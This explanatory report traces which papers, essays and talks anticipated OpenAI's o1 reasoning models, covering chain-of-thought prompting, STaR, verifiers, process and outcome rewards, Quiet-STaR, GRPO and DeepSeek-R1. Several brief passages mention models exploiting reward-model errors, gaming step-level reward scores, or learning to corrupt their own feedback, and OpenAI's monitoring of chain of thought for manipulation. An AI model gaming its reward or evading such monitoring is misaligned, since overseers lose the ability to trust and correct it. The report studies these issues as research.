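# Who predicted reasoning models before OpenAI's o1: papers, essays, talks and reports up to September 2024

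## What o1 showed, and what counts as having predicted it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers, and that has learned by trial and error which kinds of working lead to right answers. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, on 12 September 2024 and released an early version the same day. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition paper for high-school students, o1 solved about three quarters of the problems, while OpenAI's comparison model, GPT-4o, solved about a tenth. Parts of the idea had already been in print for years. Whether anyone predicted the result depends on what exactly the result was, and OpenAI published only part of it.

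### Language models and written reasoning

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. To answer a question, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and predicts again. Each prediction takes a fixed amount of computation, however hard the question is.

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed large models' poor arithmetic at least partly to this fixed budget. They had models write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before answering. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 and 7 make 6, carry 1, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8, and then gives 86. The researchers used ordinary supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate correct steps written out for it. Models trained on sums of up to eight digits without a scratchpad failed completely at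 nine and ten digits, while models trained with one improved with size. In one test, on evaluating polynomials, the researchers skipped this training and put four examples in the prompt of a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). It got 8.8% right when the examples gave only answers and 20.1% when they included a scratchpad.

Two months later, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that the same kind of prompting also worked on word problems in plain language. It put eight worked examples into the prompt, without retraining the model, and called the intermediate steps a chain of thought. One problem asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the examples in the prompt gave only answers, the model replied 27. When they included the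 working, the same model wrote out the subtraction and the addition and reached 9. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest models. Models below roughly 100 billion parameters did not improve, because the steps they wrote were fluent but made no sense.

Wei and colleagues also ran two controls. Accuracy stayed about where it was without any working when the model printed a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, and when it gave its reasoning after the answer. So extra computation alone did not explain the gain; the model had to write something useful before answering. In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues dropped the worked examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* and found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" was enough to raise scores across many tests. From then on, anyone who followed the field could know that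 written reasoning helps.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own attempts at a problem. A rule or a second model scores several attempts, and training makes the tokens in the better ones more likely. Developers of chat assistants already used RL, with a reward that came from a model of human preferences. RL on chain of thought applies the same method to the model's reasoning, rewarding either a correct final answer (an outcome reward) or each correct step (a process reward). Either way, nobody has to write worked solutions, which Wei and colleagues had called costly to collect, and the model may find ways of reasoning that no human example contains. Some methods were partway to RL, such as STaR (2022), which fine-tuned a model on those of its own chains of thought that had ended in right answers.

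### The announcement of 12 September 2024

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1 as the product of a large-scale RL algorithm that "teaches the model how to think productively using its chain of thought". The headline evidence was the 2024 AIME, which has fifteen problems. These are the percentages solved:

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per problem | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
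| Most common answer among 64 attempts | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |

With 1,000 attempts per problem and a learned scoring function to choose among them, o1 reached 93%, or 13.9 problems out of 15, above the cutoff for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The announcement's main text gives GPT-4o's score as 12%, which matches neither figure in its appendix. The fair comparison is between single attempts, where GPT-4o scored 9.3% and o1 scored 74.4%. Voting among 64 attempts, a simple way to use more test-time compute (computation at the moment of answering), raised GPT-4o's score by about four points.

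Two facts affect how large a gain anyone should have predicted. First, OpenAI released o1-preview that day, an early version of o1 that solved 44.6%, and a smaller model called o1-mini, but not o1 itself. Second, the gain varied by task. In competitive programming, o1 raised the result from the 11th percentile of human contestants to the 89th, but on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it raised the score only from 88.0 to 90.8. On some natural-language tasks, human judges did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o.

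OpenAI's other evidence was two charts, one plotting AIME accuracy against the compute used for RL and the other against test-time compute. Accuracy climbs steadily in both. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, read the test-time chart as a scaling law like the one that had driven years of investment in training, except that developers would now pay for the compute every time someone asked a question.

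The charts are weaker evidence than most readers took them to be. Their horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, points out that a straight line on such an axis means each further gain of the same size multiplies the computation required by the same factor. Running an older model hundreds of times and keeping the best answer gives a similar line. Forethought guessed that o1 does better than this brute-force method, but found little in the published data to prove it. *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, an essay in Interconnects, a newsletter about how developers train language models, adds that one can draw the test-time chart without any special machinery by running the model many times, grouping the runs by how much computation each happened to use, and averaging the scores in each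 group. However, OpenAI's remark that it tested o1 on the "maximal test-time compute setting" does suggest that it could control the amount of computation directly.

*OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news digest of the release, lists the models' size, architecture and training details among the things OpenAI did not disclose. OpenAI also hid the raw reasoning from users, and ChatGPT showed a summary instead. OpenAI said it wanted an unedited chain of thought to monitor for signs of manipulation, and that it had also weighed user experience and competitive advantage. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, objected on the day of release that developers would pay for reasoning tokens they were not allowed to see.

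The announcement also did not disclose what OpenAI rewarded in training or whether o1 used search (examining many possible continuations before choosing one), so outsiders had to guess. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* held that OpenAI had "definitely" trained o1 with some RL-based search, even though an OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 was a model and "not a system". *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a December roadmap for reproducing o1, made search one of its four components and recommended dense reward signals at intermediate steps. That same month, OpenAI (2024) published a safety document for the finished o1 that describes the training only as "large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using chain of thought". Since people who had already seen o1 were still unsure how it was trained, a forecaster in 2022 should not be faulted for getting the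 mechanism slightly wrong.

### DeepSeek-R1, the first open recipe

The first full public recipe for a model of comparable strength came in January 2025 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek's researchers trained a model called R1-Zero with RL alone, starting from a base model of 671 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict the next token. They used rules to assign rewards, rewarding a mathematics answer if it matched the known answer and a program if it passed its tests. A second reward, with the same weight, went to attempts that kept the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections. No reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

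At each training step the model tried 32 questions sixteen times each. The algorithm scores each attempt relative to all sixteen at the same question, using $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}) / \text{std}$, where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the sixteen rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. Ignoring the format reward, which is the same for every attempt that keeps the format, if four attempts are right and earn 1 and twelve are wrong and earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question, so the method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

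DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its base model with reinforcement learning (RL), and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over about 10,400 steps. Its answers grew longer during training without any instruction to write more, and it began checking its work and backtracking. DeepSeek produced R1 through further stages that mixed RL with supervised training, to make the output readable and useful outside mathematics. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the December version of o1 (a figure DeepSeek took from official reports) and 9.3% for GPT-4o. On graduate-level science questions, o1 scored higher, 75.7% to 71.5%. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after R1's training, R1 solved 75% and o1 80%, so memorised problems cannot account for much of the gain.

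To check whether R1 had picked up its habits from o1's output on the web, DeepSeek repeated the RL on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model released in August 2024, a month before o1. It reached 22.3% on the AIME, where the ordinary assistant version of the same model scored 7.9%. The ingredients therefore existed before o1 was announced. Yet DeepSeek's own first trials, on models of seven and sixteen billion parameters, had failed, with answers that grew longer and then became repetitive. Substantial gains came only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. A researcher who tried the idea on a small model in 2023 might have got a genuine negative result.

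DeepSeek also reported what failed. With process rewards, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is right. The trained model can also exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model takes a lot of computation. Tree search, borrowed from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, failed because text has far more possible continuations than a board game and because it was difficult to train a value model to judge half-finished answers. The paper warns against concluding that either approach cannot work. That caution was sensible, since *DeepSearch* (2025) later put tree search inside the RL of a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model and reached an average of 62.95% on six mathematics tests after 50 extra training steps, compared with 61.78% after 325 extra steps of ordinary training. The method saved training steps more than it improved accuracy.

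By 2026, reinforcement learning on chain of thought is a standard stage in building leading models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) uses DeepSeek-R1 as a worked example of how a research idea develops.

### Five claims and three tests

With o1's announcement and DeepSeek's recipe side by side, the thing to be predicted comes apart into five claims:

(a) The model reasons at length before it answers.

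(b) RL trains that reasoning.

(c) Results keep rising with more RL and with more thinking.

(d) The gain is large, and the statement puts a size on it.

(e) It happens by a stated date.

Search and process rewards are not on the list because R1 matched o1 in mathematics without either, and OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 uses either. Expecting search does not affect a forecaster's credit here.

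Specificity is the number of these claims that a statement makes. Nye and colleagues make one, that a model should write out its working. Their training was supervised and did not use RL. Wei and colleagues also make one. They measured a large gain, but it came from prompting a finished model, and o1's gain came on top of that. To make the size claim, a statement must put a number on how much trained or longer reasoning improves a model, either as a test score or as the extra training compute that would give the same improvement.

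Counting the claims a prediction got right isn't enough, because some claims were harder to make than others. Once chain-of-thought prompting was public in 2022, it took no foresight to say that models would reason before answering. The harder claims were that RL would be used to train that reasoning and that results would keep improving. A 2023 statement that makes only those two claims should count for more than one that says "models will think longer" and happens to get the date right.

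A forecast says that something will happen, or gives a probability, and can turn out wrong. Research papers mostly end by suggesting that a direction is promising, because their authors want others to continue the work. Kojima's abstract, for example, suggests that simple prompts "may" extract broad abilities hidden in language models, which no later result could have refuted. Both kinds of statement are evidence that an idea was circulating, but only a forecast can show that someone expected the result, so they should be counted separately even when their wording is similar.

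A prediction's publicity depends on who could have known about it at the time. Papers, posts and recorded interviews were open to everyone. An unrecorded talk reached only the people in the room, and its content now rests on their memory or their slides. The press leaks about OpenAI projects called Q\* and Strawberry gave outsiders true and useful information, but they were not forecasts, because they passed on what insiders were already building. The same is true of Bloomberg's report that the model could arrive that week, which Fortune (2024) noted on release day. Private beliefs that surface afterwards count least. The person may well have held them, but nobody else could act on them at the time, and people who turned out right tend to remember their earlier views too favourably.

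Timing covers both how long before 12 September 2024 a statement was made and any date it gives for what it predicts. A long lead is impressive if the statement is specific, but if it is vague, the extra time mostly makes it more likely to come true by accident.

Dates on documents also need checking, because papers posted online get revised. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) first appeared in July 2024, two months before o1, but its current text describes DeepSeek-R1's training stage by stage, which nobody outside DeepSeek could have done until January 2025. For any paper, only the version that stood before 12 September 2024 counts.

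## Papers that trained models on their own reasoning

DeepSeek built R1 mainly by rewarding reasoning that ended in a correct answer. A simple form of that method was published in March 2022, two and a half years before o1, and groups at DeepMind, OpenAI, Stanford and DeepSeek published related methods between 2021 and 2024. Their papers give some idea of how well the method worked on the models of the time and how far the researchers thought it would go.

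### The Self-Taught Reasoner

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started from a practical problem. Fine-tuning a model on human-written reasoning works but is expensive. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt is cheap, but it usually does worse than fine-tuning a model on a large set of plain answers. Questions that come with an answer and no working, on the other hand, are easy to find. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, uses such questions to get worked solutions out of the model itself:

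1. Put a few worked examples (ten, say) in the prompt and have the model write a chain of thought and an answer for every question in the data set.
2. Compare each answer with the known one. Keep the chains of thought that reached it and throw the others away.
3. For each question the model got wrong, ask again with the correct answer marked in the prompt as a hint. If the new chain of thought ends in that answer, keep it, and store it without the hint, as if the model had thought of it unaided.
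4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Go back to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when the scores no longer rise.

The researchers called step 3 rationalization. Without it, the model learns nothing from the questions it gets wrong, so it stops improving once it has learned what it can from the questions it already solves. In one of their examples, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. With "grocery cart" marked as correct, the model only has to explain why that answer makes sense, which is easier than finding it.

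The loop looks like imitation, since the model trains on a set of texts and learns to write more like them. But it is also, approximately, reinforcement learning. Write $x_i$ for a question and $t$ for any text the model might write in reply, chain of thought and answer together. Let $p_\theta(t \mid x_i)$ be the probability that the model writes $t$, which depends on its parameters $\theta$. The reward $R_i(t)$ is 1 if $t$ ends in the known answer to the question and 0 if it does not. Zelikman and colleagues wrote down the total reward the model should expect over the data set, which in this notation is

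$$J(\theta) = \sum_i \sum_t p_\theta(t \mid x_i)\, R_i(t)$$

$J$ is just the number of questions the model should expect to get right. To increase it, training needs its gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, and $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_i \sum_t p_\theta(t \mid x_i)\, R_i(t)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(t \mid x_i)$$

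RL researchers call this a policy gradient. There are too many possible texts to sum over, so training estimates the inner sum by averaging over texts that the model writes. The term $\nabla \log p_\theta$ is the direction that makes a particular text more likely, and ordinary fine-tuning moves a model in this direction for each text in its training set. The reward multiplies the term by 1 for a right answer and by 0 for a wrong one, so following the policy gradient amounts to fine-tuning on only the correct attempts, as steps 2 and 4 do.

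Here is an example with invented numbers. A problem asks how many eggs are left if someone buys 3 boxes of 4 and breaks 2. With probability 0.2 the model multiplies, subtracts and gets 10. With probability 0.7 it adds 3 and 4 before subtracting and gets 5, and with probability 0.1 it makes some other mistake. So $J$ for this problem is 0.2, and the model will get about two of ten attempts right. If it gets exactly two right, eight of the ten terms in the policy gradient are zero, and fine-tuning on the two correct attempts uses the other two. If the model had only one adjustable score for each of the three routes and turned the scores into probabilities with a softmax, one step of size 1 along the gradient would raise the correct route from 0.20 to about 0.25 and lower the common wrong one from 0.70 to about 0.65. The wrong route gets no penalty, but it becomes less likely because the probabilities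 must sum to one. If the correct route had started at probability zero, every term would be zero and the model would not change.

STaR matches the formula only approximately. It uses the model's single most likely attempt at each question, where the formula calls for random samples, and it takes many training steps on one batch of attempts, although the model changes after the first step. The hinted chains of thought also come from a different distribution, because the model had seen the answer when it wrote them. Zelikman and colleagues noted these differences in the paper and left a closer study of the link to others.

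They tested the loop on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. CommonsenseQA is a set of everyday questions with five options each, and GSM8K is the set of school word problems that also appeared in the chain-of-thought work. These are the percentages correct:

| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
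| GPT-J, STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-J, STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3 (about 30 times larger), fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0 | not reported |

On CommonsenseQA, the small model almost matched one thirty times its size. On GSM8K, STaR nearly doubled the score of direct fine-tuning, but the model still failed nine problems out of ten. The CommonsenseQA result needs some care because the questions have five options, so a guess is right a fifth of the time, and each lucky guess puts bad reasoning into the training set. The reasoning still seems to have improved. Twenty online raters compared explanations for questions the model had got right both before and after training, and they were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher.

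The loop also needs a model that can already reason a little. Zelikman and colleagues found that the older, weaker GPT-2 could not start the loop even on addition. This is the zero case in the egg example. DeepSeek had a similar problem years later, when its first RL trials on small models failed.

The STaR paper's last sentence describes "using examples without reasoning to bootstrap reasoning" as "a very general approach", and adds that STaR could be the basis of more sophisticated techniques in many domains. This recommends the method but doesn't predict how well it will do. The paper comes closer to a forecast in its results section, where it says that applying STaR to a model that was better to begin with should improve accuracy further. This prediction gives no size or date, but it could have turned out false, and DeepMind tested it eight months later.

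### Verifiers

Five months before STaR, OpenAI published GSM8K together with a different way of using a model's own attempts. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a second model, the "verifier", to judge solutions written by a first, the "generator". They fine-tuned the generator, a version of GPT-3, for only two passes through the training problems, then had it write 100 solutions to each problem. They labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and the verifier learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. To answer a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one the verifier rates highest.

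In "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (2021), a generator and a verifier of 6 billion parameters each, trained on the full training set, slightly beat a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters that answered once. The researchers described the gain as equivalent to about a thirtyfold increase in model size. They also extrapolated the trend for fine-tuning alone, which they admitted was naive, and found that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. They gave this as a reason to look for methods that scale better.

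Verification uses computation when the model answers, so it is an early example of results improving with more test-time compute. With the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy improved as the number of solutions per problem rose to 400, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a large enough set of solutions will include wrong ones that fool the verifier.

The paper's conclusion says "We expect verification to scale well" to problems that need more complex mathematical reasoning, but gives no number or date. This prediction concerns choosing among finished attempts, and the generator in this paper never learned from the verifier's judgments. It therefore anticipates part of o1's result, that more thinking keeps helping, but not the use of RL on the reasoning. The prediction itself held up well, since verifiers were soon working on much harder mathematics, and the improvement came with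 an argument about what the verifier should look at.

### Rewarding the answer or the steps

Cobbe's verifier learned from final answers, so a solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning counted as correct. The alternative is a process reward, which requires somebody to judge each step. Much of the research before o1 was about which works better, and many people expected process rewards to be the key ingredient.

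Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback in natural language, using a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K. One method, like STaR, fine-tuned the model on attempts that reached the right answer, but kept every correct attempt out of 96 per problem. A second used RL against a reward model trained, like Cobbe's verifier, on final answers. A third trained the reward model on human judgments of individual steps in 1,560 solutions, and the model chose each step from 96 candidates by the reward model's score. Some runs started from a model prompted with five worked examples, and others from a model already fine-tuned on GSM8K's human solutions.

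These are the percentages of problems that each version got *wrong*, first when it gave its single most likely answer, and then when a reward model weighted a vote among 96 answers:

| | One answer | Weighted vote among 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with five examples | 54.3 | 27.8 |
| + RL on final answers (STaR's rule) | 36.4 | 16.6 |
| + RL on outcome-trained reward model | 31.5 | 13.8 |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | 41.1 | 14.1 |
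| + RL on final answers | 35.0 | 14.2 |
| + RL on outcome-trained reward model | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| + RL on step-trained reward model | 34.4 | 12.9 |

So the expectation in the STaR paper held. Uesato and colleagues pointed out that STaR's method had left GPT-J with an error rate of 89%, but left their larger DeepMind model with 23.5%. Most of that difference has other causes, because the second figure uses majority voting among 96 answers and the larger model already solved 45.7% of the problems from worked examples alone. Comparing single answers before and after training, the larger model still gained more from the method, 17.9 points against 7.6 for GPT-J.

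Rewarding answers and rewarding steps produced nearly equal accuracy, but answer rewards need much less labelled text, because the known answer to a question is only one to four tokens long while a written solution takes hundreds. A reward model trained only on final answers also agreed with human judgments of steps 85% of the time, more often than it agreed with the final-answer labels it had trained on (77%). The researchers thought that such a model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer internally. They warned that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a correct answer.

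Uesato and colleagues measured how often a solution with the right final answer contained a wrong step. With majority voting, the rate was 11.4% for a model fine-tuned on human solutions and 19.8% for one that started from worked examples and was trained on final answers. In one problem, a man uses two face masks per outing and goes out three times a day. The model correctly finds that he uses six masks a day, then writes that there are "2 days in a day", multiplies six by two and gets the right answer of 12 for two days. Training against a reward model instead of the final answer alone lowered the rate to 5.5%.

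As a rule of thumb, the paper recommends outcome rewards for tasks with a reliable and complete way to check the result, and process rewards for the rest. It also warns that systems could learn to corrupt their own feedback, and suggests that process rewards would discourage this. It says its conclusions might be specific to math word problems, and ends with the hope that later work will explore how far they generalise. The paper does not predict o1, and one of its results points the other way. When RL started from the fine-tuned model and the weighted vote was used, it lowered the error only from 14.1% to 12.7% at best. A careful reader in late 2022 could have concluded that RL adds little once a developer has human solutions and a good verifier.

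Six months later, OpenAI found that training a verifier on individual steps worked clearly better than training it on final answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 and MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. OpenAI paid people to mark each step of the model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The verifier learned to predict these labels and scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was right. For each test problem, the generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions and the verifier chose one, which was correct for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. A verifier trained on final answers did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the step-trained verifier's lead grew with the number of solutions. *AI capabilities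 can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimated the advantage of step labels over answer labels at about 8%.

Memorised test problems could have inflated these scores, so the researchers repeated the test on more than 200 questions from recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training. Choosing among 100 solutions per question, the step-trained verifier was right on 72.9% of questions, the answer-trained one on 63.8%, and majority voting on 61.3%.

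The two large verifiers had been trained on different sets of solutions, so the difference between them might not have come only from the labels. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large step-trained verifier in place of human labellers and trained small verifiers on identical solutions with different kinds of label. The verifiers trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to how little a "wrong" label on a long solution to a hard problem teaches, since almost all such solutions contain an error somewhere, while a step label marks where the error is. They also suggested that DeepMind had found a tie because a small amount of step labelling performs about as well as a large amount of answer labelling, and step labelling does better only when the amounts of both increase.

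"Let's Verify Step by Step" appeared sixteen months before o1, and one sentence in its section on scope comes closer than anything else in these papers to what OpenAI did next. It calls "finetuning the generator with RL" a "natural next step" but says the paper intentionally does not focus on it. The sentence names the right training method and the right place to apply it, and readers could have acted on it. But it only suggests that somebody should try RL, and the paper doesn't estimate what RL would add. The conclusion calls process supervision "underexplored" and looks forward to work on how far the methods generalise.

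### Whether step rewards were necessary

Reasoning models don't need rewards for their individual steps, at least for mathematics, since R1 matched o1 on the AIME without them. By the summer of 2023, a reader of this literature might well have expected such rewards to be necessary, and o1 itself may have used them.

Lightman and colleagues tested how well a verifier picks the best of many finished solutions from a fixed generator, so R1 does not show that they were mistaken. In RL the generator changes, and it moves towards whatever the verifier overrates. The decline Cobbe found after 400 solutions is a mild form of the same problem. According to *VeriGate* (2026), models trained directly on the scores of step-level reward models can exploit quirks in those scores without reasoning any better. Existing step-level reward models also typically fail on problems harder than those of GSM8K and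 MATH, according to a 2024 finding cited in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025).

Only DeepMind's comparison, in the last row of the table above, had used step rewards in RL. For single answers, RL with the step-trained reward model had a higher error rate than RL with the answer-trained one (34.4% against 31.2%), and with the weighted vote the two were about equal. This 2022 result was a hint that outcome rewards might be enough, but a weak one, because the step-trained model had learned from 1,560 labelled solutions and OpenAI later used nearly fifty times as many.

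Step rewards may return in another form. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) blames their problems on the learned judge, which a model can game just as it can game a learned judge of final answers. It proposes using a program to check each step that is of a type a program can check. The safety argument for step rewards also doesn't depend on accuracy. Uesato's team found more unsound reasoning behind right answers when only the answers were judged, and R1's success doesn't make that less of a concern.

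### Quiet-STaR

STaR needs questions with known answers, and somebody has to collect those. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, replaced the questions with ordinary web text. The model reads a page, and after every token it writes several short hidden thoughts. It then predicts how the page continues. A thought is good if it makes the real continuation more likely. For thought $j$ at a given place in the text, the reward is

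$$r_j = \log p_j(\text{continuation}) - \log \bar p(\text{continuation})$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives the true next few tokens after that thought, and $\bar p$ is the average over all the thoughts it tried at that place. Training makes thoughts with a positive reward more likely. The researchers dropped the negative rewards because training was more stable without them, which brings the method back towards STaR, where good attempts count and bad ones simply vanish.

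A small added network sets the relative weight of the predictions made with and without thinking. At the start of training the thoughts are mostly noise, and without this mixing they would make the model's predictions worse.

Quiet-STaR trained Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on web pages heavy in mathematics. Without training on either test, the model improved from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. Longer thoughts gave larger gains. Thinking made no difference on most tokens and helped mainly on hard ones, such as the name of the theorem to apply or the start of the next step in a proof.

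The GSM8K scores are low because the model had to answer without writing out any working. When the researchers let it reason step by step in writing and took a majority vote of eight answers, the model without Quiet-STaR training scored 40.6% on a sample of 128 problems, and the trained model scored 47.7%. Chain-of-thought prompting and voting raised the score much more than the new training did.

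Quiet-STaR appeared in March 2024, six months before o1, and makes the strongest prediction in this group of papers: "The same techniques applied to a better model would likely yield disproportionately better results". Zelikman and colleagues based this on the fact that gains from reasoning had often grown with the model. They deserve credit for expecting the gains to grow faster than the model's quality, though they did not say how much better the results would be. They also saw a benefit in the method's heavy computation, because it offered a general way to turn extra computation into better predictions, which comes close to the idea behind o1's test-time chart. Their technique differs from OpenAI's, however. o1 writes one long chain of thought before answering a question, while Quiet-STaR inserts a short thought after every token. *Fast Quiet-STaR*, a 2025 follow-up, even ends with an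 RL stage that moves the model back to ordinary prediction without the thoughts.

### DeepSeekMath and GRPO

The algorithm behind R1, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), was also public before o1. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) as a modification of an older method. The paper's seven-billion-parameter model had trained on 500 billion further tokens, a large part of them mathematics from the web.

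The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the value function, to predict the model's reward, and counts an attempt as good if it earns more than predicted. This second network takes up a lot of memory. GRPO replaces its prediction with the average reward of a group of attempts, as in the formula given earlier for R1. GRPO also adds to the objective a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the model, and it works with both reward models and simple rules.

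The invented egg problem shows how GRPO differs from STaR. Two of ten attempts are right, so the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. STaR gives each correct attempt a weight of 1 and each wrong one a weight of 0. GRPO gives each correct attempt (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2 and each wrong one (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5, so it directly makes the wrong routes less likely. On an easier problem where nine of ten attempts are right, GRPO gives each correct attempt only about +0.33 and the single failure −3. A correct attempt at the egg problem therefore gets six times the weight of a correct attempt at the easier one, whereas STaR weights them equally.

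*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, gives the model's score on MATH as 51.7% for single answers and 60.9% for a majority vote among 64, and attributes both scores to the choice of training data and to GRPO. This was a remarkable result for an open model of that size, and close to the scores of the leading closed models, but it doesn't show how much RL contributed by itself. The model's developers reported that RL still helped when scores were already high, which was more encouraging than DeepMind's small gains on top of fine-tuning.

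*DeepSeekMath*, published seven months before o1, offers "several potential directions for more effective reinforcement learning". The company followed them, and the result was R1. But *DeepSeekMath* does not predict in its conclusion that the same algorithm on a much larger model would match the best systems in the world, and there was no other public statement at the time of what it would do at scale.

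### How the gains compare with o1's

The tests differ in difficulty, so raw percentage points mislead. A somewhat fairer measure is the share of a model's errors that the method removed, which is simple arithmetic on the published scores:

| | Before (%) | After (%) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues, STaR on CommonsenseQA, against direct fine-tuning | 60.0 | 72.5 | 31% |
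| Zelikman and colleagues, STaR on GSM8K, against direct fine-tuning | 5.8 | 10.7 | 5% |
| Uesato and colleagues, RL on final answers, GSM8K | 45.7 | 63.6 | 33% |
| Uesato and colleagues, RL on outcome-trained reward model, GSM8K | 45.7 | 68.5 | 42% |
| Lightman and colleagues, step-trained verifier on recent exams, against majority voting | 61.3 | 72.9 | 30% |
| Zelikman and colleagues, Quiet-STaR on GSM8K | 5.9 | 10.9 | 5% |
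| o1 against GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME, one attempt | 9.3 | 74.4 | 72% |

The best earlier result falls well short of o1's, and o1 achieved its result on a much harder test while improving on a much stronger starting model. The 2021 verifiers do better if gains are measured by equivalent model size, but they needed 100 attempts per problem to match a thirtyfold increase in size.

The table shows a trend, though it rests on very few data points. RL on final answers helped a 70-billion-parameter model more than a 6-billion-parameter one, and two of the papers stated that better models should gain more. Extending the trend to a GPT-4-class model would have suggested a large gain. But the experiments ran for only a few rounds of training, and they used either models that could barely do the task or a test on which a good model with a verifier had left little room for improvement.

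These papers also gave little evidence that reasoning would get longer with training, or that longer reasoning would help. A GSM8K problem takes two to eight steps. When the model trained with STaR took a different number of calculation steps from the human solution, it usually took fewer. Solutions in DeepMind's run with step rewards stopped after fifteen steps at most, and thoughts in one of the Quiet-STaR runs were 16 tokens long. R1's answers, by contrast, kept getting longer as training went on.

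## Arguments from Go, chess and poker

Before o1, no paper that trained language models on their own reasoning reported a gain as large as o1's, but researchers who built game programs had measured larger gains years earlier. Go and poker programs played far better when they examined possible continuations before each move than when they moved immediately. Several people cited this as a reason to expect language models to benefit from longer thinking. One was Noam Brown, who co-created the first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit poker and later worked on o1.

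### How a program learns from its own search

A strong Go player sees at a glance which few moves deserve attention, then reads ahead to find out which one works. Go programs work the same way. A neural network takes in the position and gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win, called the value. A search then tries the promising moves and the replies to them.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how this works in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017. During training it ran 1,600 simulations for each move. A simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree of possible moves, at each point taking the move with the highest sum of two terms:

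$$Q + U, \qquad U \propto \frac{P}{1+N}$$

$P$ is the probability the network gave the move, $N$ is the number of simulations that have already gone through it, and $Q$ is the average value of the positions they reached. $U$ is larger when $P$ is high and $N$ is low. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update $Q$ for each move that led there.

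In an example with invented numbers, the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.3. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, untried moves start at 0, and the constant in $U$ is 1. A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.3, so the first simulation tries A. The network rates the resulting position at −0.2, which lowers A's score to −0.2 + 0.6/2 = 0.1. The next simulation therefore tries B and finds a position worth +0.3. B now scores 0.3 + 0.3/2 = 0.45, and the search stays with B unless something deeper in the tree lowers its value. If B ends up with 90% of the visits and A with 10%, repeated use of the same network has reversed its initial ranking of the two moves.

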